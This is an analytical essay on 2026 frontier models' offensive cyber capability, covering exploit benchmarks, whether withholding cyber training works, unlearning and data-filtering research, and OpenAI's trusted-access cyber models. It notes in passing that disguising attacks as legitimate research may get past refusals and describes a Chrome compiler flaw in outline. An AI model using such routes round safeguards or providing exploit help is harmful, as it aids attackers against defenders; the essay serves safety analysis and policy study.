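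The scores of 79.4% and 80% differ by about five targets, which is a tie, but the test may be too easy at its lowest level to show a difference. Mythos Preview scored on 76.7% of targets, so three models that differ widely on other tests are within four points of one another on this one. Anthropic had just dropped CyberGym from its system cards because the best models were near the maximum, and scores on the crash part of OSS-Fuzz may be approaching the maximum too. It also counts only memory crashes, so it misses flaws in a program's logic, and it does not reward avoiding false alarms, which Epoch AI considered a large part of Mythos Preview's advantage.

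The numbers for full control, the top of the scale, are small. If the two models were equally good at achieving it, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would still occur by chance about one time in twenty.

The Firefox test provides firmer evidence on exploits. Anthropic gives the model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, along with the crashing inputs, and runs five trials on each category. As in April, there is no sandbox. The model has to work out which crashes are usable, then build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. Controlling a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, earns half marks.

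The Firefox test gives the model the crashes at the start and measures how well it sorts and exploits them, so Anthropic seems wrong to read the results as further evidence that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 turned 13% of its partial successes into full exploits, Opus 5 turned 60% and Mythos 5 turned 98%. A gap of 131 to 221 is far too large to be chance, although the trials overlap. If most of the exploits still rely on the same two bugs, as in April, the test mostly measures how reliably a model can exploit those two.

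The gap is smaller on ExploitBench. This test keeps the standard defences on and gives the model the patch for each flaw. Its scoring program repeats each exploit under several memory layouts so that a lucky guess at an address doesn't count. Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132. Opus 4.8, which also had no cyber-focused training, produced two. On ExploitGym, the larger academic test, Opus 5 stays close to Mythos 5 when each has two hours per flaw but falls behind when each has six, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5*.

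The difference almost disappears in complete attacks on a network. The UK AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 and judged them about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. On "Doing Life", a newer range with antivirus software on every machine and other basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model. However, it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. It did not complete the industrial range "Cooling Tower".

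This is probably because these ranges require little of the exploit development in which Opus 5 lags. The institute builds them around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which it says are common in real networks. An intruder who finds an administrator's password in a file doesn't need to defeat Chrome's memory defences. So whatever Anthropic held back in Opus 5 would matter most in attacks on well-maintained software and least in attacks on the small, badly protected organisations that are already easiest to attack.

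### Whether the missing training explains the gap

The best argument that reduced cyber training works is that Opus 5 codes about as well as Mythos 5 but is worse at exploits. In the system card, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some, with large gains in agentic coding. If exploit skill were purely a by-product of coding skill, Opus 5 should be about as good at exploits as Mythos 5. Ordinary programmers also seem to have lost little. Perhaps some security practice would have made Opus 5 a slightly better programmer, as the *SecureVibe* results would suggest, but its customers still got a leading coding model.

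Model size may account for some of the gap. Opus 5 sells for half the price of Fable 5, which is consistent with a smaller model, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed its size, architecture, training data or methods. A larger model might do better on the long, fiddly problems that exploits pose without scoring higher on standard coding tests.

The system card contains a hint that, outside cybersecurity too, two models can get similar test scores while one has greater depth. On automated tests of chemistry and biology, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model there on the basis of additional evidence. The ExploitGym result also fits a difference in depth, because a model with more depth should make better use of four extra hours. However, a model with more practice at exploits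 should too, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Comparing Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on hard low-level programming unrelated to attacks would help explain why Opus 5 trails on Firefox exploits. Writing part of a compiler or debugging a memory allocator requires much of the same knowledge of how programs use memory. If Opus 5 trailed by as much on these tasks, size or general depth would be the better explanation, but if it kept up, the better explanation would be that it had less cyber practice.

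Elicitation, meaning how well testers draw out what a model can do, is a smaller worry here. Some models stop early, so on ExploitBench Anthropic tried prompting them to continue when they did. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 stages, still below Mythos 5's 10.80. But Anthropic used the benchmark's standard scaffold rather than building one to improve scores. A determined attacker would build one, and nobody knows whether Opus 5 or Mythos 5 would gain more from it.

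None of these confounds explains the rise from 22 Firefox exploits with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5. Anthropic says it gave neither model cyber-focused training, so the policy can't account for a sixfold difference between them. The simplest explanation is that general improvement also improved exploit skill, as the by-product hypothesis predicts. However, Opus 5's training data included synthetic data from other models, and if a Mythos-class model wrote some of it, Opus 5 may have picked up a little of that model's skill at reasoning about memory. This is speculation, but a developer could easily let a skill back in this way after deciding to leave it out.

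Opus 5 came close to the level that had worried Anthropic in April, even though the cyber training was left out. It produced about three quarters as many Firefox exploits as Mythos Preview and scored on slightly more OSS-Fuzz targets. Anthropic evidently didn't think the training policy was enough, because it also gave Opus 5 largely the same safeguards as Fable 5. The main exception is that Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities.

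The policy also denied little to an attacker who could get past such safeguards, because a less dangerous model adds protection only when the same company doesn't also offer a more dangerous one. Fable 5 was on sale at the same time and had the full Mythos 5 skill underneath, so the attacker would sensibly use that instead.

### What the policy implies about the Mythos models

In April, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview in hacking. In July, it said Opus 5 had received no cyber training. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presented the model's weaker exploit skill as deliberate.

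These two statements are hard to reconcile. If Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without any cyber training, then withholding such training from Opus 5 cannot explain why Opus 5, a later model, wrote fewer Firefox exploits than Mythos Preview did. If the policy does explain the difference, Mythos Preview must have had some relevant training.

A difference in size could reconcile the two statements. Mythos Preview might have been large enough to pick up the skill unaided, while Opus 5 was not quite large enough. In that case, Anthropic's policy had little effect, and Opus 5 lagged mainly because it was a smaller model.

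Another possibility is that Anthropic started training on cyber tasks only with Mythos 5. That could explain why Mythos 5 succeeded in more Firefox trials than Mythos Preview (88.4% versus 70.8%), but not why Mythos Preview succeeded in more than Opus 5 (52.4%).

The third possibility is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on some security tasks within a large mixture of programming exercises, without intending to produce an expert exploit writer. That would be consistent with Anthropic's statement that it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which describes only an aim. The statement that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" describes the contents of the training, and would not be true of a model trained on such a mixture. This possibility seems the most likely of the three, because a company has little reason to decide against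 cyber tasks for one line of models unless such tasks were already part of its usual training or about to become part of it. However, it is still an inference from the wording of two sentences.

### Opus 5.5

On 1 September, Anthropic reported that its new Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Three weeks later, it released Opus 5.5 and reported in the system card that the model met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, but showed no indication that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. By October, Anthropic's support page for security professionals, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), described Opus 5.5 as "our most capable cyber model yet".

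*Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*, by the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), reports CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5, again with safeguards off. In July, the same Opus 5 scored 33.7% on a test of that name, for which Anthropic used nine of the benchmark's challenges. Either the selection or the settings must have changed since then. The September scores are comparable with one another but not with July's, and a 19-point shift in an unchanged model is a good reason to be cautious when comparing any scores across system cards.

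It is unclear whether Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training. In the summary at the front of Opus 5's system card, Anthropic says it did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks. The matching paragraph for Opus 5.5 has no such statement, and neither does the support page. An omission from a summary is weak evidence that the policy ended, but if Anthropic had produced its strongest hacking model without any cyber training, it would have had good reason to say so, if only to warn others.

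If Anthropic did keep the policy, general improvement took the Opus line from well behind Mythos 5.1 to level with it or better in the 60 days between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Leaving out cyber practice would then have delayed that level of skill in the Opus line by at most 15 weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June. That would strongly support the by-product hypothesis and be bad news for any developer hoping to sell a top programming model that can't write exploits.

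If Anthropic dropped its policy of limiting cyber training, the jump is roughly what one would expect from restoring that training, and targeted training looks more important. The policy would then have kept vulnerability-finding skill separate from general coding ability until Anthropic chose to end it.

The coding results are inconclusive. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Opus 5.5 largely outscored Fable 5.1, which cost two and a half times as much. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that a tester used it to complete a 680,000-line code migration in under a day. A general improvement big enough to raise exploit skill is therefore plausible. But Opus 5 also led on coding, and that was not enough to close the gap in July.

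In either case, protection now had to come from outside the model's training. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 what it called a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, meaning that its classifiers would block more harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones got through. The model itself refused less than before. In tests as a coding and computer-use agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared and helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks most often.

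Anthropic's cheaper models soon had the same need. Sonnet 5.5 followed in late September. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first Sonnet to ship with cyber safeguards. It also beat the company's flagship on a test of agentic coding. Its predecessor, Sonnet 5, had failed to produce a single full exploit on ExploitBench only a few months earlier.

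When Opus 5.5's safeguards stop a sensitive cyber request, they usually pass it to Opus 4.8, which can still help with much ordinary security work but is far worse at writing exploits.

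## Experiments that remove cyber knowledge from open models

Anthropic has not published how it reduced cyber skill in its Opus models, so outsiders can't tell how much this also reduced their programming ability. Researchers who work with open models, whose weights anyone can download, publish their methods along with test scores from before and after applying them. Most of them start with a trained model and try to remove its cyber knowledge.

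### How unlearning works

An unlearning experiment needs two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as descriptions of attacks, and the retain set covers what it should keep. The researcher then trains the model further on both, with opposite aims. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, write the usual recipe as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r + \lambda \mathcal{L}_f$$

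Training lowers the total loss $\mathcal{L}$. $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and lowering it makes the correct next words more likely. $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the negated training loss on the forget set, so lowering it makes the correct next words there less likely. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the forgetting term. Because $\mathcal{L}_f$ has no lower bound, a long enough run will ruin the model's language in general. Koh and colleagues try to limit this damage by applying the forgetting term more strongly to words the model predicts with low confidence, such as names, than to words like "the".

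Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) that researchers still use as a point of comparison. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{T_f}\sum_{t=1}^{T_f}\left\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\right\|^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\left\|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\right\|^2\right]$$

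Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set and $x_r$ a passage from the retain set. $T_f$ and $T_r$ are their lengths in tokens, $t$ indexes the tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages. $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer of the model in training, and $h_0(t)$ is the activation at the same layer of an untouched copy. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector, drawn once and then kept fixed, and $c$ scales it. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two vectors. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight given to retention. A code sketch in Bau Lab's *AI Safety* uses 6.5 for $c$ and 1,200 for $\alpha$.

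The forget term pushes the model's activations on hacking text towards a meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers without useful input. The retain term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. The two terms conflict wherever hacking text and ordinary text produce similar activations, as one would expect if hacking skill overlaps with general coding ability.

Researchers also have to decide which text belongs in which set. WMDP's cyber forget and retain sets both come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) explains that different keyword lists separate them. A tutorial on exploiting buffer overflows would contain keywords from the forget list, but a server program that copies a name without checking its length probably would not, even though finding such flaws is the skill in question.

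### WMDP-Cyber and the 2026 results

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, of which 1,987 make up WMDP-Cyber. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Researchers want a model's score to fall close to that while its score stays the same on MMLU, a general exam of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

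The 25% target stands in for the score of a model trained from scratch without the forget set, which would be the proper comparison but is too expensive to train. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that such a model would probably score somewhat higher than 25%.

The most promising recent result comes from Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. Their method works without changing the model's weights. They sort the forget set into clusters of similar documents and record the average activation for each cluster. A small separate text model then compares each incoming message with the clusters. If the message is close to one, the system rotates the main model's activations away from that cluster's direction while keeping their length the same. Otherwise, the main model runs as usual.

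Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, insert small components called adapters into the middle layers and restrict the changes to directions that the retain set hardly uses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from both studies. Zephyr-7B is a chat model with 7 billion weights, and Yi-34B-Chat has 34 billion. Gradient ascent means using the flipped loss alone.

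| Study | Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turani and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | gated redirection | 43.10 | 26.47 | 58.90 | 58.05 |
| Turani and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | RMU | 43.10 | 28.20 | 58.90 | 57.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | adapters (low-rank version) | 44.49 | 33.10 | 60.78 | 49.25 |
| Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | RMU | 44.49 | 30.43 | 60.78 | 42.40 |
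| Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | gradient ascent | 44.49 | 24.31 | 60.78 | 24.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | Yi-34B-Chat | adapters | 49.7 | 27.4 | 72.6 | 71.0 |

A low WMDP-Cyber score means little by itself. Gradient ascent, for example, leaves the model guessing on both WMDP-Cyber and MMLU. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of the same problem. Its method, which uses no retain set, lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber score by only about 3 to 5 points. More aggressive settings lowered it further, but the MMLU score collapsed.

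RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by 1.4 points in one study and 18 in the other. Different tuning may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that Wang and colleagues describe their MMLU average as focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. If so, RMU mostly damages subjects close to the one removed, as programming is to hacking, and an average over all 57 MMLU subjects understates that damage.

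Yi-34B-Chat lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, so larger models may be better able to keep cyber knowledge separate from general knowledge. However, this evidence comes from one model, and in the same set of results, the starting biology and cybersecurity scores for Llama-3-8B appear to be swapped.

Gated redirection avoids most of the damage because unrelated messages never trigger it. But the knowledge stays in the weights, and Turani and colleagues intend the method for models that a developer runs on its own machines. In practice, it works more like a classifier than like removing knowledge. The result shows that a small text model can recognise a hacking exam question, which is easier than recognising a dangerous programming job.

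### What a lower score measures

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) checked a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions by hand and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One is about the command that changes a file's permissions, which every programmer on a Unix-like system needs to know. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should still get such questions right.

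Easley and Farquhar worked out what this does to the target. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58%. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its usual accuracy on the other 20, it would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

A model that knew only the 20 harmless answers would score 37%. The paper's own method lowered the model to the same score, with almost no change on MMLU or in how well the model predicted written answers to harmless computing questions. RMU lowered the score about three points further, but the model's outputs then often contained strings of nonsense.

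The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which starts at 43%, gives a target of about 28%. The 26.47% from gated redirection is therefore, if anything, slightly too low, although a gap of a point or so could be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget set covers only 10 to 15% of WMDP-Cyber. They first checked whether any keyword from each correct answer appears in the forget set, and found a match for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions. They then read five of the cybersecurity matches and found information relevant to the question in only one. Five matches are far too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between biology and cybersecurity is large enough to take seriously.

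If the forget set doesn't teach most of the answers, a method that brings the score down to chance must be disrupting abilities beyond what the set covers. One of the five questions gives the model a C program and asks what checksum it prints. A model that can no longer follow the program step by step to answer it has lost a programming skill. Hu and colleagues conclude that a low score can come "either from genuine knowledge removal or from broader capability disruption".

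Most of the benchmark tests recall of facts, such as the first step in setting up a particular attack tool. No question requires the model to search a real program for an unreported flaw. A model that can no longer name any attack tool could still find a missing length check.

The MMLU score can also be misleading. *Position* (2024) describes a test of Zephyr-7B after RMU, in which researchers replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. The model's score dropped sharply, even though the right answer was still among the options. If cyber unlearning behaves the same way, the trigger words would be words like "overflow", "injection" and "authentication", which appear constantly in ordinary code and bug reports. Programmers would run into the damage every day, but it would barely affect the MMLU score.

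### Programming left unmeasured

Some unlearning studies test programming ability but try to remove something other than vulnerability-finding skill. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025), for example, uses examples of insecure code as one of its forget sets. The aim is to stop a model from writing insecure code, but a model that never writes such code could still be good at finding it.

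*Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) removes knowledge of outdated library functions from coding models. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, two standard unlearning methods kept 95.2% and 94.5% of the original coding performance on average. Versions that also taught the model the modern replacements kept 101.1% and 97.1%. Removing even narrow knowledge can therefore lower a small model's coding score by about 5%, unless the training also replaces what was removed. It is unclear what could replace hacking skill.

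Both studies measure coding with HumanEval, in which models write short, self-contained functions. It doesn't test working in a large codebase, using tools or debugging over many steps, so it measures little of the work that people now buy coding models for.

The models are also small. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses models as large as Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, but much of the literature still relies on Zephyr-7B, which dates from 2023. Zephyr-7B can rarely repair bugs in a large project or find new vulnerabilities, so experiments on it can't show whether those two skills can be separated.

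### Keeping cyber text out of the core model

Filtering removes the unwanted text before training starts, so the knowledge doesn't have to be removed from the model afterward. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) showed that this works for knowledge relevant to biological weapons in a model with 6.9 billion weights, and that the effect lasted through substantial further training. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), in earlier experiments on language models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models.

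Code is harder to filter than biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for filtering parts of documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and removing the whole document discards useful data. A security patch is an extreme example because the repair itself reveals the flaw, so removing individual words doesn't help.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question of staged release. Most of the team is from AE Studio, and two co-authors are from Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, gives a model a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a cybersecurity text, the cybersecurity module always learns from it, but the core does so only some of the time. Removing the module afterwards should remove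 most of what the model knows about the subject. A developer could then train one model, leave the module in for vetted users and take it out for everyone else.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, research papers and code. Four sensitive subjects had about 40 million tokens each: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. They measured how well the model predicted text and converted the result into a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on it as well as an ordinary model given 60% as much training. With the modules removed, the ratio stayed near 1 on the core material, including ordinary code, and fell on the removed subjects about as far as it did with filtering.

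GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data, with an average ratio on the removed subjects of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This matters for cybersecurity because nobody could label every security-relevant passage in billions of lines of code. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap on removed subjects widened with size while the core stayed nearly intact.

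These results are encouraging for separating security knowledge from coding knowledge. But the cybersecurity texts were research papers, while the core trained on a large public collection of source code. Removing the module therefore made the model worse at predicting security papers. It may not have affected the model's ability to detect that a program writes past the end of its memory, which it could have learned from the code. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when skills overlap heavily, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

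None of these filtering, module or unlearning studies tests agentic coding, in which a model works through a real codebase with tools. The improvement with size also may not carry over to cyber knowledge, because a larger model may well be able to work out why a piece of code is unsafe, whereas it can't guess the contents of virology papers it has never seen.

### CTF-Dojo, training in the other direction

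Training a model on security exercises also gives some idea of how much hacking ability depends on such practice. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, built 658 capture-the-flag challenges that run in sealed containers. Two general models attempted them, sometimes with hints from published solutions, and solved 274. The researchers kept 486 records of successful attempts, removed the hints, and used the records to train Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

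This tiny amount of training raised scores by up to 9.9 percentage points on three other sets of hacking contests. The 32-billion-weight model scored 31.9%, which Zhuo and colleagues compare to the scores of much larger general models of the time. The Qwen3 models were general models that could already program, and they had probably learned most of the relevant security facts but lacked practice in using them. Training on 486 examples can hardly have taught them computer security from nothing.

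That supports the targeted-training hypothesis, at least for contest puzzles. It also suggests that WMDP-Cyber measures the wrong thing, because unlearning studies remove facts, while CTF-Dojo improved results by adding practice. A developer that keeps its weights private could withhold real skill by leaving out the practice, as Anthropic says it did with Opus 5. If a developer publishes its weights, others could add the practice themselves, since the training set needed is so small.

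Some of the gain may have little to do with hacking. The training data also included hundreds of examples of an agent using a command line and not giving up, which would help with ordinary debugging too. Training another copy on 486 ordinary debugging sessions would show how much of the 9.9 points came from that. Contest puzzles also differ from real software. They always have a flaw to find, and cryptography was the largest category among those the two general models solved.

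### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would start with an open model that is good at both finding vulnerabilities and general coding. GLM-5.2 is a plausible candidate, since CAISI rated it close to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber skill. The researchers would apply several unlearning methods to it, each at several strengths, and include plenty of difficult low-level programming in the retain set.

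They would then test the model's bug repair and vulnerability discovery on real code. For repair, the model would fix ordinary bugs reported after its training ended, and they would check the fixes with the projects' own tests. For discovery, it would search old versions of programs, without hints about where to look, for flaws that maintainers found and fixed after the same date. False alarms should count against it. Exploit development needs its own score, because the Opus 5 results suggest that it may be easier to separate from programming ability than discovery is.

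Repairing security bugs uses both skills, so it should also have its own score. The experiment also needs a control copy that forgets something irrelevant, such as nuclear physics, to show how much unlearning of any kind reduces programming ability. With 500 repair tasks and a score near 60%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a small loss would be easy to miss unless every copy attempted the same tasks.

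If vulnerability discovery fell by three quarters while repair stayed within a few points of the control, a developer could reasonably hope to sell a strong programming model that is poor at finding flaws. The by-product hypothesis would look much more plausible if discovery and repair fell together at every strength and with every removal method, though the methods might be too crude to separate them. Training two models from scratch, one without security material, would mostly remove that doubt, but it would require two full training runs at the size where models find real vulnerabilities.

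## OpenAI's cyber models and trusted-access programmes

Since April 2026 OpenAI has sold its general models widely and kept security-specific versions of them for vetted customers. This spares OpenAI the difficult task of removing cyber knowledge from the general models. But the arrangement holds back hacking skill only if the security version can do things that the general model cannot. If the security version has the same skill and only refuses fewer requests, OpenAI has already released the skill in the general model and is withholding only permission to use it.

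### Permission without new skill

OpenAI started in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model it had directly trained to identify vulnerabilities. It made no separate cyber version, so everyone who bought the model for programming also got its vulnerability-finding skill. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Trusted Access for Cyber loosened these controls for verified users. OpenAI warned that the controls might affect developers doing security-related work while the company was still adjusting them.

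OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the model had fewer restrictions on sensitive work such as vulnerability research, and was available only to users in the highest tier of trusted access. Some of OpenAI's partners had complained that earlier models refused requests that could serve either attack or defence.

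GPT-5.4-Cyber also seemed to have a new skill that would help attackers a lot. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* reports that it added reverse engineering of binaries. But by 7 May OpenAI was listing the same skill among the tasks that its new general model, GPT-5.5, would do for verified users. Either the general model had caught up in about three weeks, or the main change in GPT-5.4-Cyber was that it refused fewer requests.

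The May release is easier to judge, because OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access on sample requests. The first is for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, the web toolkit. With ordinary access, a classifier flags the chat, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that detects affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit that breaks into it.

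In the second request, the user asks for the exploit to run a command on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the restricted version, builds a tool that lists targets, tries the exploit on them and saves the output from any machine it breaks into.

Users with trusted access got the same GPT-5.5 model as ordinary users, but with different safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber further, but described it as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks". OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to score higher on every cyber test.

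Anyone who could buy GPT-5.5 already had a model with nearly all the skill of the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, although refusals and classifiers limited its use. With those safeguards off, GPT-5.5 built working exploits for 120 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak for GPT-5.5 would have had little reason to want GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Withholding permission can still be worthwhile. Many would-be attackers have no reliable jailbreak, and few programmers need to run an exploit on somebody's live website, so refusing that request barely affects ordinary programming. Refusing to write the React exploit affects it more, because a programmer might want the exploit to check that a patch works.

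### Training for skill

Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June to make it "more permissive and more capable". According to CyberMaterial, the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities, up from 81.8% for the May version. The 3.8-point gain is real but modest, and means about a fifth fewer failures. Since OpenAI had not meant the May version to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, the June version probably improved on the general model by about the same amount.

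By August, OpenAI ran its cyber access through a programme called Daybreak, which now had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them the purpose-trained cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. The company built this model on its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained it both to refuse less and to be better at finding zero-days and chaining exploits.

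OpenAI's cyber models refused far fewer advanced requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote a set of these requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled a sample request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome, which would be useful for hijacking somebody's accounts.

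Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to these requests because it removes the classifiers around Sol, while Sol itself still refuses. The figures count how often a model complies and not how good its answers are, so they can't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber is more skilled. On skill, OpenAI's four comparisons between the two models are mixed:

| Test | What the model has to do | Better result |
|---|---|---|
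| ExploitGym | turn known flaws into working exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI's zero-day test | find new flaws in current open-source code and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI's discovery and report test | find flaws, prove them and write them up | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench | build full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber lost on the report test because it sometimes writes shorter reports. On ExploitBench, the gap narrowed when OpenAI let the models take 600 turns instead of the standard 300. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason longer, so some of its wins may come from using more computing power. The security training seems to have made the model better at particular tasks, but not at hacking in general.

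The ExploitBench result also shows that Sol's refusal rate is a poor measure of its skill. With Daybreak Blue access, Sol refused 98% of the advanced requests, yet it was the better of the two at writing browser exploits in the standard test. Presumably it accepted the benchmark's tasks because they looked like legitimate research. Someone who made an attack look equally legitimate might get the same help.

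GPT-5.6-Cyber found that the compiler in Chrome's JavaScript engine skipped a safety check when converting certain values to integers, which could produce an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could wrongly treat it as inside the list and omit the usual bounds check. An attacker could then read or overwrite neighbouring memory, as with the missing length check in the server example. GPT-5.6-Cyber also found a flaw that would let the attacker escape the engine's own sandbox. These findings show that the model is good at both discovery and exploitation, but it is unclear how much of that skill came from the extra training, since Sol might have found the same flaws.

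### GPT-6 Cyber and its small lead

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding security flaws and proving they can be exploited, while staying within the targets a researcher has authorised. OpenAI built it on GPT-6 Astra, a general model that went on sale in September with the same "Critical" rating for cyber capability. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the version of Astra on general sale reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits.

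OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that Irregular, an outside AI security laboratory, found the two models broadly comparable in an assessment included in the system card. GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps, and neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. The two findings are compatible, since a model can win most tests by small margins. The exception for long tasks matters because breaking into a whole company network is one of them.

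Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Each exploit could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. A similar study in July with GPT-5.6 Sol produced fewer than a fifth as many.

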